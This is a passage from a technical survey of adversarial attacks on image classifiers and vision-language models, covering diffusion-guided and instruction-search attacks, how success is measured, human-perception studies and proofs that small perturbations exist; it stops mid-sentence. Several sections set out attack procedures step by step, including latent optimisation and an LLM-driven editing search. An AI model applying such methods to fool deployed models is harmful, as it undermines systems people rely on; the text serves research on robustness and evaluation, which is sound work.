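The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The network learns to predict the noise from z_t, and subtracting its prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture. Suppose one encoded value is 2, its noise is 0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The mixture z_t is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is (1.9 − 0.3)/0.8 = 2, which is the original value. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and partially applies this correction many times.

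The attack by Jiang and colleagues, called APA, edits a given photograph as follows:

1. **Encode.** An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent z₀.
2. **Invert.** The attacker runs the denoising steps backwards to reach a noisy latent z_T. Denoising z_T again nearly reproduces the photograph.
3. **Alter the latent.** The attacker denoises and decodes z_T, shows the picture to a surrogate classifier, and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z_T. Each value of z_T then moves by 0.04 in the direction that raises the loss, and never further than 0.4 from its start. The attacker repeats this ten times.
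4. **Guide the denoising.** During the last ten denoising steps, the surrogate's gradient also pushes each intermediate latent towards an error.
5. **Decode.** A decoder turns the final latent into the adversarial image.

The attack applies projected gradient descent with momentum to the latent z_T instead of the pixels. Because even slight noise in z_T can turn the photograph into a different picture, Jiang and colleagues first train a small set of extra weights to reproduce that one photograph. When they tried to optimise similarity and attack success together, the attack succeeded more often by making the picture less similar to the original.

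Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, start from random noise instead of an inverted photograph. At each of 1,000 steps, the diffusion model first denoises towards the true class, giving x̄. The attacker then adds a nudge towards the wrong label t:

x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log p_f(t | x̄)

Here p_f(t | x̄) is the probability the attacked network assigns to the wrong label, σ is the noise level and s sets the strength of the nudge. To make the result resemble a particular photograph, ScoreAdv blends in a noisy copy of it, mostly in the regions that influence the classifier. It then adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process.

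The table compares these attacks with two colour attacks that both teams tested. All the images used for the success figures were generated using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean greater similarity to the original.

| Attack | Tested by | Success on ResNet-50 | Average transfer | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Jiang and colleagues | 97.2% | 32.0% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
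| cAdv | Huang and Tang | 92.5% | 32.3% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Natural Color Fool | Jiang and colleagues | 91.4% | 41.9% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Natural Color Fool | Huang and Tang | 91.4% | 36.9% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| APA, altering the latent | Jiang and colleagues | 99.7% | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| APA, altering the prompt | Jiang and colleagues | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| ScoreAdv | Huang and Tang | 97.6% | 51.2% | 0.12 | 0.83 |

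The two teams agree fairly well on how often the colour attacks succeed but not on their image quality. They measured an SSIM of 0.98 and 0.71 for the same attack, cAdv, so we can't tell from their figures whether APA or ScoreAdv changes a photograph less. The two versions of APA can be compared more fairly. Altering the encoded text prompt instead of the latent kept the pictures much closer to the originals but lowered the transfer rate by 26 points.

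Jiang and colleagues also used a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph's appearance. Unaltered photographs scored 4.99, hue-shifted ones 5.00 and those altered by APA's latent version 5.39. Because the score doesn't separate photographs from copies with the wrong colours, it is poor evidence that an attack would go unnoticed.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, do without a surrogate network. Their attack sends decoded images to the target network during denoising and uses the returned probabilities to choose the next change. With up to 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven networks from 89.4% to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for transferred APA images. Its images had an FID of 59.6, compared with 72.0 for APA and 57.8 for unaltered photographs (lower is better).

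Chen and colleagues made the attack even stronger by steering the denoising towards the network's second-choice class. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4, and they warn that this guidance can add features of the competing class to the image. If it does, a prediction of that class is less clearly wrong.

### Searching over written instructions

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over sentences instead of latents. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack, published in September 2026, looks for an ordinary editing request that makes a network misclassify a photograph. The attacker sees only the network's scores and may query it at most 100 times per image. Each round goes as follows:

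1. Gemma 4 E4B, an open model that reads images and text, looks at the photograph, its label and the record of earlier attempts. It writes three editing instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for materials or colours. It may not name another class or replace the object.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out each instruction.
3. The target network scores each edited picture. The attack computes the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive when the network errs.
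4. If the network errs, Gemma compares the picture with the original and judges whether the subject survived and the edit looks plausible. If Gemma approves, the attack ends.
5. Otherwise, the attack joins the best instruction to the others one at a time and keeps each addition that raises the score. Gemma receives the results and writes more specific versions of the best instruction in the next round.

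The table compares its success with that of MCGAttack, an earlier query attack that changes pixels within a limit. The last column counts queries for successful attacks only.

| Network | Type | MCGAttack | Adversarial Scenario Attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.6% | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 49.4% | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | Transformer | 23.8% | 89.3% | 12.8 |
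| DeiT | Transformer | 26.6% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | State-space | 32.1% | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| MambaVision | State-space and transformer | 20.9% | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Adversarially trained | 44.3% | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception v3 | Adversarially trained | 52.8% | 97.7% | 6.1 |

State-space networks read image patches as a sequence and update a memory with each patch. The attack succeeded on every type of network, but comparing it with a pixel-limited attack makes it look stronger than it should, because an editor can replace the whole background. It fooled the two networks trained on pixel attacks most often. They are also the oldest designs in the table apart from ResNet-50, so their training may not be the cause.

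Song and colleagues also took instructions that had succeeded on one image and applied them unchanged to 50 new images of the same class, across 430 classes. With instructions found against Swin, Swin misclassified 36.7% of the new images, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5%, and the average over eleven networks was 43.4%. This suggests that some backgrounds or kinds of weather mislead networks about a whole class.

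Those percentages overstate the effect of the edits because they count every edited picture that a network misclassified, even if it had also misclassified the original. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network got 24% of unaltered photographs wrong. Instructions that Gemma wrote without the structured search produced errors on 31.1% of images, so the search added about 12 points.

### Who decides that the label survived

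Song and colleagues use Gemma both to write the edits and to judge them. They also score the images automatically for similarity and quality, but neither score measures whether people would give the same label. The reported success rates therefore depend heavily on how often Gemma accepts a picture whose subject has changed.

Even a good judge can pass many invalid pictures, because a search for errors favours them. Suppose ten of 100 edited pictures have lost their subject. A network that works correctly will give all ten a different label, and each will count as an error. If the network also mislabels nine of the 90 intact pictures, the judge sees 19 candidates, more than half of them invalid. Even if it rejects nine of the ten invalid pictures and passes all the valid ones, one success in ten is false. Repeated attempts make this worse, since the search can continue until the judge passes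 an invalid picture. Gemma's objections are also added to the record that shapes the next instructions, so later edits may increasingly contain flaws that Gemma misses.

An automatic judge can also wrongly reject a valid adversarial example if the example fools the judge as well as the target. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that a judge such as CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, limits a test to images on which CLIP itself is robust.

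Hu and colleagues' attack generates pictures from written descriptions, and they propose two safeguards for measuring its success. One is to use coarser labels, because confusing a great white shark with a tiger shark counts as an error under ImageNet's labels but shows little about whether the network can recognise a shark. When they required the network to miss the broader category, the success rate of their attack, built on ResNet-50, fell from 62.0% to 47.9%.

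The other safeguard is a harmless twin. The generator must produce a second, similar picture from the same description without attacking the network. The test counts a success only if the network classifies the twin correctly and the adversarial image wrongly:

relative success = pairs with a correct twin and a wrong adversarial image / pairs with a correct twin

If the network classifies 80 of 100 twins correctly and misclassifies the adversarial partners of 48 of those 80, the relative success is 60%. The twin shows that the generator can follow the description, and a small LPIPS distance between the two pictures suggests that the attack did not replace the subject. The test does not need a second network to label the adversarial image, but it assumes that the generator is not rewarded for producing misleading twins, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

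Sometimes it is unclear which label is correct. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, found that strong attacks distort the main object, so they add a less prominent second object to absorb much of the change. In one version, the second object belongs to the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. A network that predicts this class has correctly identified something in the picture, and is wrong only under the convention that a picture has one label, taken from its main subject. The researchers therefore asked people which object was the main one.

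### Synonyms, and a check on the automatic judge

Unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed by an invisible amount, so an attacker who edits a sentence can only try to keep it natural and preserve its meaning. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), attacks text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those with words that have similar numerical representations, or embeddings. Another network encodes the whole sentence before and after the change, and TextFooler rejects a substitution if the two encodings differ too much.

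Those similarity thresholds determine which edits count as successes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people about the output of synonym attacks and found that many substitutions changed the meaning, while 38% introduced grammatical errors. They then raised the thresholds to match what people accepted as the same meaning, and added a grammar check. The attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the earlier successes had depended on lenient checks. Image attacks need not drop as much, since an editor can change a background without touching the subject, but the result shows how much a success rate can depend on a threshold that no one has checked against human judgment.

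## What human observers notice and what sways them

Researchers chose the usual pixel budgets without testing them on observers. In later tests at a budget of 16/255, people found 42% of the altered images in one study and 88% in another. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked people to do.

### Judging one image at a time

For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people recruited online judged photographs of birds, each 224 pixels wide. They first saw a clean example and one altered at 8/255, then another clean example and one altered at 1/255, to warn them that the change could be hard to see. Each person then judged 50 images, consisting of ten photographs shown clean and altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

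Participants detected the changes in more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and a majority of those altered at 4/255, but almost always missed the faintest changes, at 1/255, which left the images practically clean. These misses show that participants did not score well at 8/255 by calling every image perturbed. The study suggests that changes of 8/255 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks".

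In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on M-Attack-V2, their attack on vision-language models, and found much lower rates. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as perturbed or clean. On average across ten groups, they flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also flagged 2% of the clean images in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test.

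In another test, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, when all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages have to average 50%. They show which attacks are easier to see, but not that 70% of M-Attack-V2's images would pass unnoticed.

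The ranking also differs from a ranking by norm. SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's in both L1 and L2 norm, but people picked AnyAttack's images far more often.

### Comparing two images

People who see the original beside the altered copy can compare the two instead of judging whether a single picture looks odd. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side and asked which one was perturbed, with the option of answering that both were the same. The perturbations were meant to stop someone from training an image generator on a person's photographs, so they were not evasion attacks, but they had the same kind of pixel limit. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each limit. On average, volunteers were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255, 60.8%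 at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255.

Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance, because there were three possible answers, and conclude that changes of 4/255 are indistinguishable. But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. If volunteers guessed evenly among the three answers whenever they saw nothing, a score of 35% means that they saw the change in only 2 or 3% of pairs; if they answered "the same" instead, they saw it in 35%. The total error rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Xu and colleagues also give z-scores of 1.23, 0.28 and −0.39, but these add little, because converting the three percentages directly gives nearly the same values.

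A study of adversarial patches shows that people do admit to seeing nothing. A patch attack changes only one region of a picture, usually without a limit on the size of the change, and most patches are obvious. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed one to be invisible. To choose where to put it, their method divides how much the network relies on each possible region by how easily a person would notice a change there. It assumes that people notice changes least in heavily textured areas. The method then raises or lowers the three colour values of each pixel together, which changes the brightness but not the base colour. The patch covers 14% of the picture and made four ImageNet networks give the chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time.

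Dutta and Zhang tested the invisible patch on 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of a clean and an altered image and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both adversarial". Half the pairs contained the invisible patch, and half contained a patch of the same size made by ordinary PGD with a limit of 16/255. Participants identified the image with the PGD patch 94.5% of the time and the one with the invisible patch 4.2% of the time.

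Random guessing among four answers would give 25%, so participants who saw nothing must mostly have called both images clean. The comparison is also direct evidence against using a pixel limit to measure visibility, because the patch with a limit on each pixel was obvious, while the patch without one was nearly impossible to find.

### Why the detection rates differ

The table sets the pixel-limited results side by side.

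| Images | Participants | Possible answers | Found at 4/255 | Found at 8/255 | Found at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, one at a time | 330 | Perturbed, clean | Over 50% | Over 80% | – |
| M-Attack-V2, one at a time | Ten groups | Perturbed, clean | – | 27.4% | 42% |
| Faces, in pairs | 26 | Left, right, the same | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| PGD patches, in pairs | 28 | Left, right, both clean, both adversarial | – | – | 94.5% |

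The 42% and the 88.3% may describe changes that are about equally visible. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, separates how visible a change is from how readily people report one. It assumes that every image arouses some suspicion, that altered images arouse more on average, and that people answer "perturbed" when their suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

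d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, the shares of 42% and 2% give d′ = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85. At 8/255, 27.4% and 6.9% give −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88.

The same theory predicts that a person with that sensitivity, shown a clean and an altered image side by side, would choose correctly about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. Xu and colleagues' volunteers scored 88.3% and 60.8%, though they could also lose points by answering "the same". The calculation is rough, because it uses group averages and compares different attacks on different pictures. But it suggests that Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged few images partly because they were cautious. They almost never flagged a clean image, and people that cautious will leave many altered ones unflagged.

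The opposite probably happened with the birds. Four-fifths of those images were altered, so a suspicious viewer would usually be right. Participants had also seen what to look for, and each photograph appeared five times, so they could compare one version with their memory of another.

Participants in a study by Göpfert and colleagues noticed noise more easily when it fell on smooth areas, which take up more of a portrait than of a photograph of gravel. Displaying a small image at a large size also makes its individual pixels easier to see. Researchers have little control over display size in online studies because participants use their own screens.

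Participants in all four studies were warned that some images were altered. People who aren't looking for tampering would presumably notice less, so these rates better reflect careful inspection than ordinary use. Even so, a limit of 16/255 clearly doesn't keep altered images indistinguishable from the originals. Many people see the difference at 8/255, and the evidence for 4/255 is mixed.

### SCOOTER: a test for colour and diffusion attacks

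Semantic attacks have no pixel limit to vary, so the question becomes whether their images look as genuine as ordinary photographs. SCOOTER, the testing framework of Fazlija and colleagues, tests this part of their criterion for a successful attack. It uses only images that have exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success on an image that the model already misclassified, or by steering the model towards a second label that is also correct. For an original image x and its altered version x′, the average ratings must satisfy

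|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". With the tolerance Δ at 0.2, an attack would use up the whole tolerance if one rating in five dropped by a single step. Fazlija and colleagues chose this margin after simulating many smaller groups of participants and looking at how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied.

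Participants, recruited through an online service, had to read the digits in five colour-blindness plates and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. These pictures were modified by hand in a photo editor so that participants would not learn to recognise a particular attack. Each person then rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack, without necessarily seeing both versions of any picture. Six more images served as attention checks. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 completed it and passed every check.

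Most studies look for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one doesn't prove that an attack is imperceptible, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore start by assuming that the gap between the average ratings exceeds 0.2, and an attack passes their test only if the data make that implausible.

Three of the six attacks change colours (the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool), and the other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack edits the encoded picture while trying to preserve its layout. AdvPP samples pictures that are close to the original in meaning and likely to be misclassified. ACA searches among encoded pictures, but its results often resemble the original only vaguely. The table gives the average ratings from all 346 participants.

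| Attack | Participants | Success against the network | Altered images | Unaltered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

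All six failed by a wide margin. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance, and AdvPP fooled the network on only one image in twelve. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often, but its images looked the most modified. The hue shift, the oldest and simplest attack, produced images that looked less modified to people than those from cAdv, Natural Color Fool or DiffAttack. That comparison is not entirely fair, because people rated only the images on which each attack had succeeded, and the hue shift succeeded on few.

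Participants also rated unaltered photographs lower when these were mixed with images from AdvPP or ACA, and they took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. People began to doubt the real images when the altered ones were harder to spot. This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues' participants mistook more clean images for altered ones at 8/255 than at 16/255.

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues point out that fooling it may take cruder edits than fooling an ordinary network, and the colour changes in their images look stronger than those in the attacks' original papers. Their participants had also just practised finding edited pictures. The results are therefore strong evidence that alert viewers notice these attacks when the target is a defended network. It remains unclear whether unsuspecting viewers would notice attacks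 on an ordinary network, although the attacks would have to close a large gap of more than one point.

### Automatic substitutes for observers

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried cheaper judges. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate each image separately on the same scale. It rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real. It worked best on the attacks that people also found most obvious, rating 89% to 95% of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's.

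Automatic quality scores did worse. A ranking that combined eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, although people had found its images the least convincing, and put AdvPP and ACA last. On one of the eight, a metric related to FID, Natural Color Fool's distance from real photographs was 147 and AdvPP's was 1,865. Sample size probably explains part of this gap, because such distances tend to be higher for small collections, and there were about 240 AdvPP images and about 2,700 from Natural Color Fool.

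Scores that compare each altered image with its own original avoid that problem. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 of them, and even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. For three of the six attacks, its correlation was near zero.

### Split-second choices

Whether people notice a change to a picture is separate from whether it affects what they see in it. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) investigates whether they also transfer to people.

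The researchers could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they built each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once. In front of each network they placed a filter that blurred the image towards its edges, because human vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations pushed images of cats towards "dog", spiders towards "snake" and broccoli towards "cabbage", or the reverse. Each perturbation had a size of 32/255, which people could notice on the screen, but the object stayed recognisable.

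Thirty-eight people sat 61 centimetres from a screen and classified images by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean images, so a small influence becomes measurable.

Any noise might increase observers' errors by degrading the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues therefore turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture, but it no longer lines up with the image and has little effect on networks.

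A later study by an overlapping team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), analyses the results as its first experiment. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

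This doesn't prove that the noise made dogs look like cats. Someone with only two buttons to choose from will press "cat" more often if the dog is merely harder to recognise. The noise could also cover the features that distinguish the two animals, while the flipped noise would not. Veerabadran and colleagues found signs of this when they gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. Participants still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

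Elsayed and colleagues also object to defining adversarial examples as imperceptible, or as inputs on which a model disagrees with people. Under either definition, no image could be an adversarial example for a person. They instead count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean original. For attacks on networks, this matches the usual definition as long as the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows.

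### Choices with unlimited time

To remove the time limit and the large perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues changed the question. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as people liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The true content of the photograph can't decide the answer, because it is the same in both versions. Perturbations ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

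- In Experiment 2, both versions came from a photograph of the animal or object in the question. One perturbation made networks more confident of that label, and the other made them less confident.
- In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something else. One version carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- In Experiment 4, one version carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, "truck". The question alternated between which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck.

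In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more often than the 50% expected by chance. They chose it between 53% and 55% of the time in Experiment 2 and between 55% and 57% in the other two, at 95% confidence, and the rate rose with the size of the perturbation.

Each design addresses a weakness in the others. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might simply have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. Experiment 3 matched the noise exactly, but the noise that lined up with the picture looked more distorting than its mirror image, so people might have chosen the more distorted version. A control experiment indicated that they didn't. Experiment 4 is the hardest to explain away, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question. Its weakness is that "which of these omelettes looks more like a cat?" is a strange question that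 people may interpret in different ways. Shuffling the data removed the effects, and Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual images caused the effect in Experiment 4.

At the smallest budget, 2/255, the effect was still reliable but tiny. Cohen's d was about 0.2 in each experiment, and people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted image 52% of the time. A network not used to build the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, it determined 4% of the human choices and about 71% of the network's.

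Perturbations built on some networks swayed people more than those built on others. In a fifth experiment, at 16/255, people chose between a perturbation built on vision transformers and one built on convolutional networks, both aimed at the same class. They clearly preferred the transformer version (Cohen's d = 0.91). The transformer perturbations had more edges, and people tended to choose the image with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whatever the details of the network's design.

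### Whether people can decipher adversarial images

An earlier dispute concerned much more visible changes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone tested people on images that had fooled networks, from synthetic shapes and textures to obviously altered photographs, and found that people's choices agreed with the networks' answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). As Veerabadran and colleagues summarise the reply, the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and the experiment's design.

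The answer options can strongly affect the results of such experiments. Suppose a network labels a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus. A person offered "school bus" or "pillow" may well pick the bus because of its colours, without seeing a bus. Adding "wasp" to the list could change the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the changes in these experiments' images were so visible that a person could guess how other people would answer. Agreement of that kind is weak evidence about images that look unaltered. Some of the synthetic images also had no original label to preserve.

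The later experiments partly support both sides. People lean in the same direction as networks, even at budgets where nobody could reasonably guess the intended answer by looking for an object in the noise, but the lean is very weak. It is detectable at 2/255 because there were so many trials. If the 96 real trials per person were divided evenly among the four budgets, Experiment 4 collected about 9,300 choices at 2/255. With that many choices, random guessing would typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point, so a result of 52% is hard to attribute to luck.

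### Noticing a change and being swayed by it

These experiments distinguish between noticing a change and being swayed by it, two effects that the word "imperceptible" conflates. People can notice a change and still name the object correctly. Most people could find the altered face at 16/255, yet participants who only had to name the object in Veerabadran and colleagues' pictures made few errors at the same budget. A change may also sway people who don't notice it. The people who judged bird photographs did poorly at detecting the faintest changes, while changes of 2/255 were enough to bias choices between two pictures. The detection and choice experiments used different people and images, so they make it likely but don't prove that the same perturbation was both unseen and influential.

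An image that biases people in this way can still be a valid adversarial example. Someone who picks one of two omelette images as slightly more cat-like still calls it an omelette, and a network that labels it "cat" is still wrong. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that only networks respond to the perturbation.

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to influence many people slightly, for example by making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They tested only pictures of objects and animals, and it is unknown whether a perturbation can change an impression such as trust. Their participants also had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When people view a single picture normally, their answers depend mostly on what it clearly shows.

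## Proofs that small adversarial changes exist

An attack shows that one network errs near one image. Several groups have tried to prove more generally that small adversarial changes must exist. Some proofs show that typical weights make a network's answer easy to flip. Others use the geometry of high-dimensional space and apply to any classifier that makes some errors.

### The distance in a random network

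Proofs about the network usually assume random weights, as in a network before training. The network labels an input x by the sign of a score f(x). The theorems state that for a given x with d values and most choices of weights, an input with the opposite label lies within an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d of x.

A linear classifier shows where this figure comes from. Let f(x) = w·x, where the weights w are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that ‖w‖ is close to 1. The positive and negative terms of the sum mostly cancel, which leaves a score of about ‖x‖/√d. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the decision boundary, which is also about ‖x‖/√d. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses this example to argue that no general theorem could guarantee a much smaller distance.

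If a typical pixel value is 0.5, then ‖x‖ is 0.5√d and the distance is of order 0.5 at any resolution. Since ‖x‖ grows as pixels are added, the change shrinks relative to the image as 1/√d. The table uses a distance of exactly 0.5.

| Colour image | Values, d | Length, ‖x‖ | Change relative to ‖x‖ | Change per value, if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 1.8% | 2.3 brightness levels |
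| 224×224 | 150,528 | 194 | 0.26% | 0.33 levels |
| 1,024×1,024 | 3,145,728 | 887 | 0.06% | 0.07 levels |

An attacker limited to whole levels could move the 224×224 image the same distance by changing about 16,000 of its values by one level each.

### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the result, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected networks, in which every unit reads the whole previous layer. The units used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, and the attacker follows the gradient in very small steps. An earlier proof by Shamir and colleagues showed that changing a few input values is enough to change the network's classification, but it didn't limit how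 far each value moves, so the altered pixels might not be valid.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the assumption of shrinking layers for networks with one hidden layer and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. With ReLU, the attacker can even use the same direction for every input, similar to the universal patterns that work on many photographs. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* removed the remaining limits on width.

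Proofs for convolutional networks took longer because these networks share filters, so the entries of a layer's weight matrix are not independent. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist for them, including those with ReLU, but gave no method for finding one. His general bound on the distance to an adversarial example depends on the number of channels (values stored at each position) rather than on d, the total number of input values. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound is of little use for such images.

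Daniely and Mehalel closed both gaps in February 2026. They proved that for any fixed input x with d values, none larger than 1, one gradient step of constant length flips the label with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. When most of the values are well away from zero, that length is of order ‖x‖/√d.

### The proof in three steps

Their proof establishes three facts, each with high probability:

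1. **The output is bounded.** The score is a sum of many random terms that largely cancel, so |f(x)| is at most some constant a, however large the image.
2. **The gradient is not small.** Its length at x is at least some constant C, because each layer passes on a fixed share of any change that reaches it.
3. **The gradient barely changes nearby.** Within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

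Suppose the score is positive. The attacker takes a step of length 2a/C against the gradient. The slope along the way is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so the score falls by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

The score starts at a or less, so it ends below zero and the label flips. For example, with a = 1 and C = 0.5, a step of length 4 lowers the score by at least 1.33. This makes Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument precise.

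The third fact is the hardest to prove. A step of constant length changes the input to each hidden unit slightly, and each unit has less influence on the output as the image grows, so the gradient's total change tends to zero. This holds only if no layer stretches the change too much. To bound the stretching, Daniely and Mehalel split a convolutional layer into its spatial frequencies, which the layer processes separately. The matrix for each frequency is small enough for standard results on random matrices to apply.

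### What the theorem assumes

The number of layers must stay constant as the image grows, because the guaranteed gradient shrinks with every layer. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, since Bartlett and colleagues show that a sufficiently deep random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

The proof also limits the network's width. The number of channels can at most about double from one layer to the next, and the number in every layer, including the input, must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. The constant is so large that, for a 32×32 grid, one of the proof's bounds on the failure probability stays above 1 until the narrowest layer has about 1,500 channels.

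Finally, the activation function must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, but it does cover smooth versions of ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that ReLU networks behave the same way.

The theorem therefore describes how the distance scales but does not closely constrain its actual size. With the most favourable values for a single convolutional layer, the constants in the proof allow a step more than 14,000 units long, whereas a 224×224 image is at most 388 units long. Experiments suggest the true distances are far smaller. Bubeck and colleagues tested random fully connected networks with one to six hidden layers and found that the step needed stayed about the same as the input and the layers grew. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the output for every sampled input once there were more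 than 50 input values and 50 hidden units.

### Concentration of measure

The geometric proofs use concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that this property means that, in many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any large enough set.

A sphere of radius 1 is the standard example. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere and a band reaching 0.1 beyond the equator together cover 55% of the surface. In n dimensions, the same region covers at least

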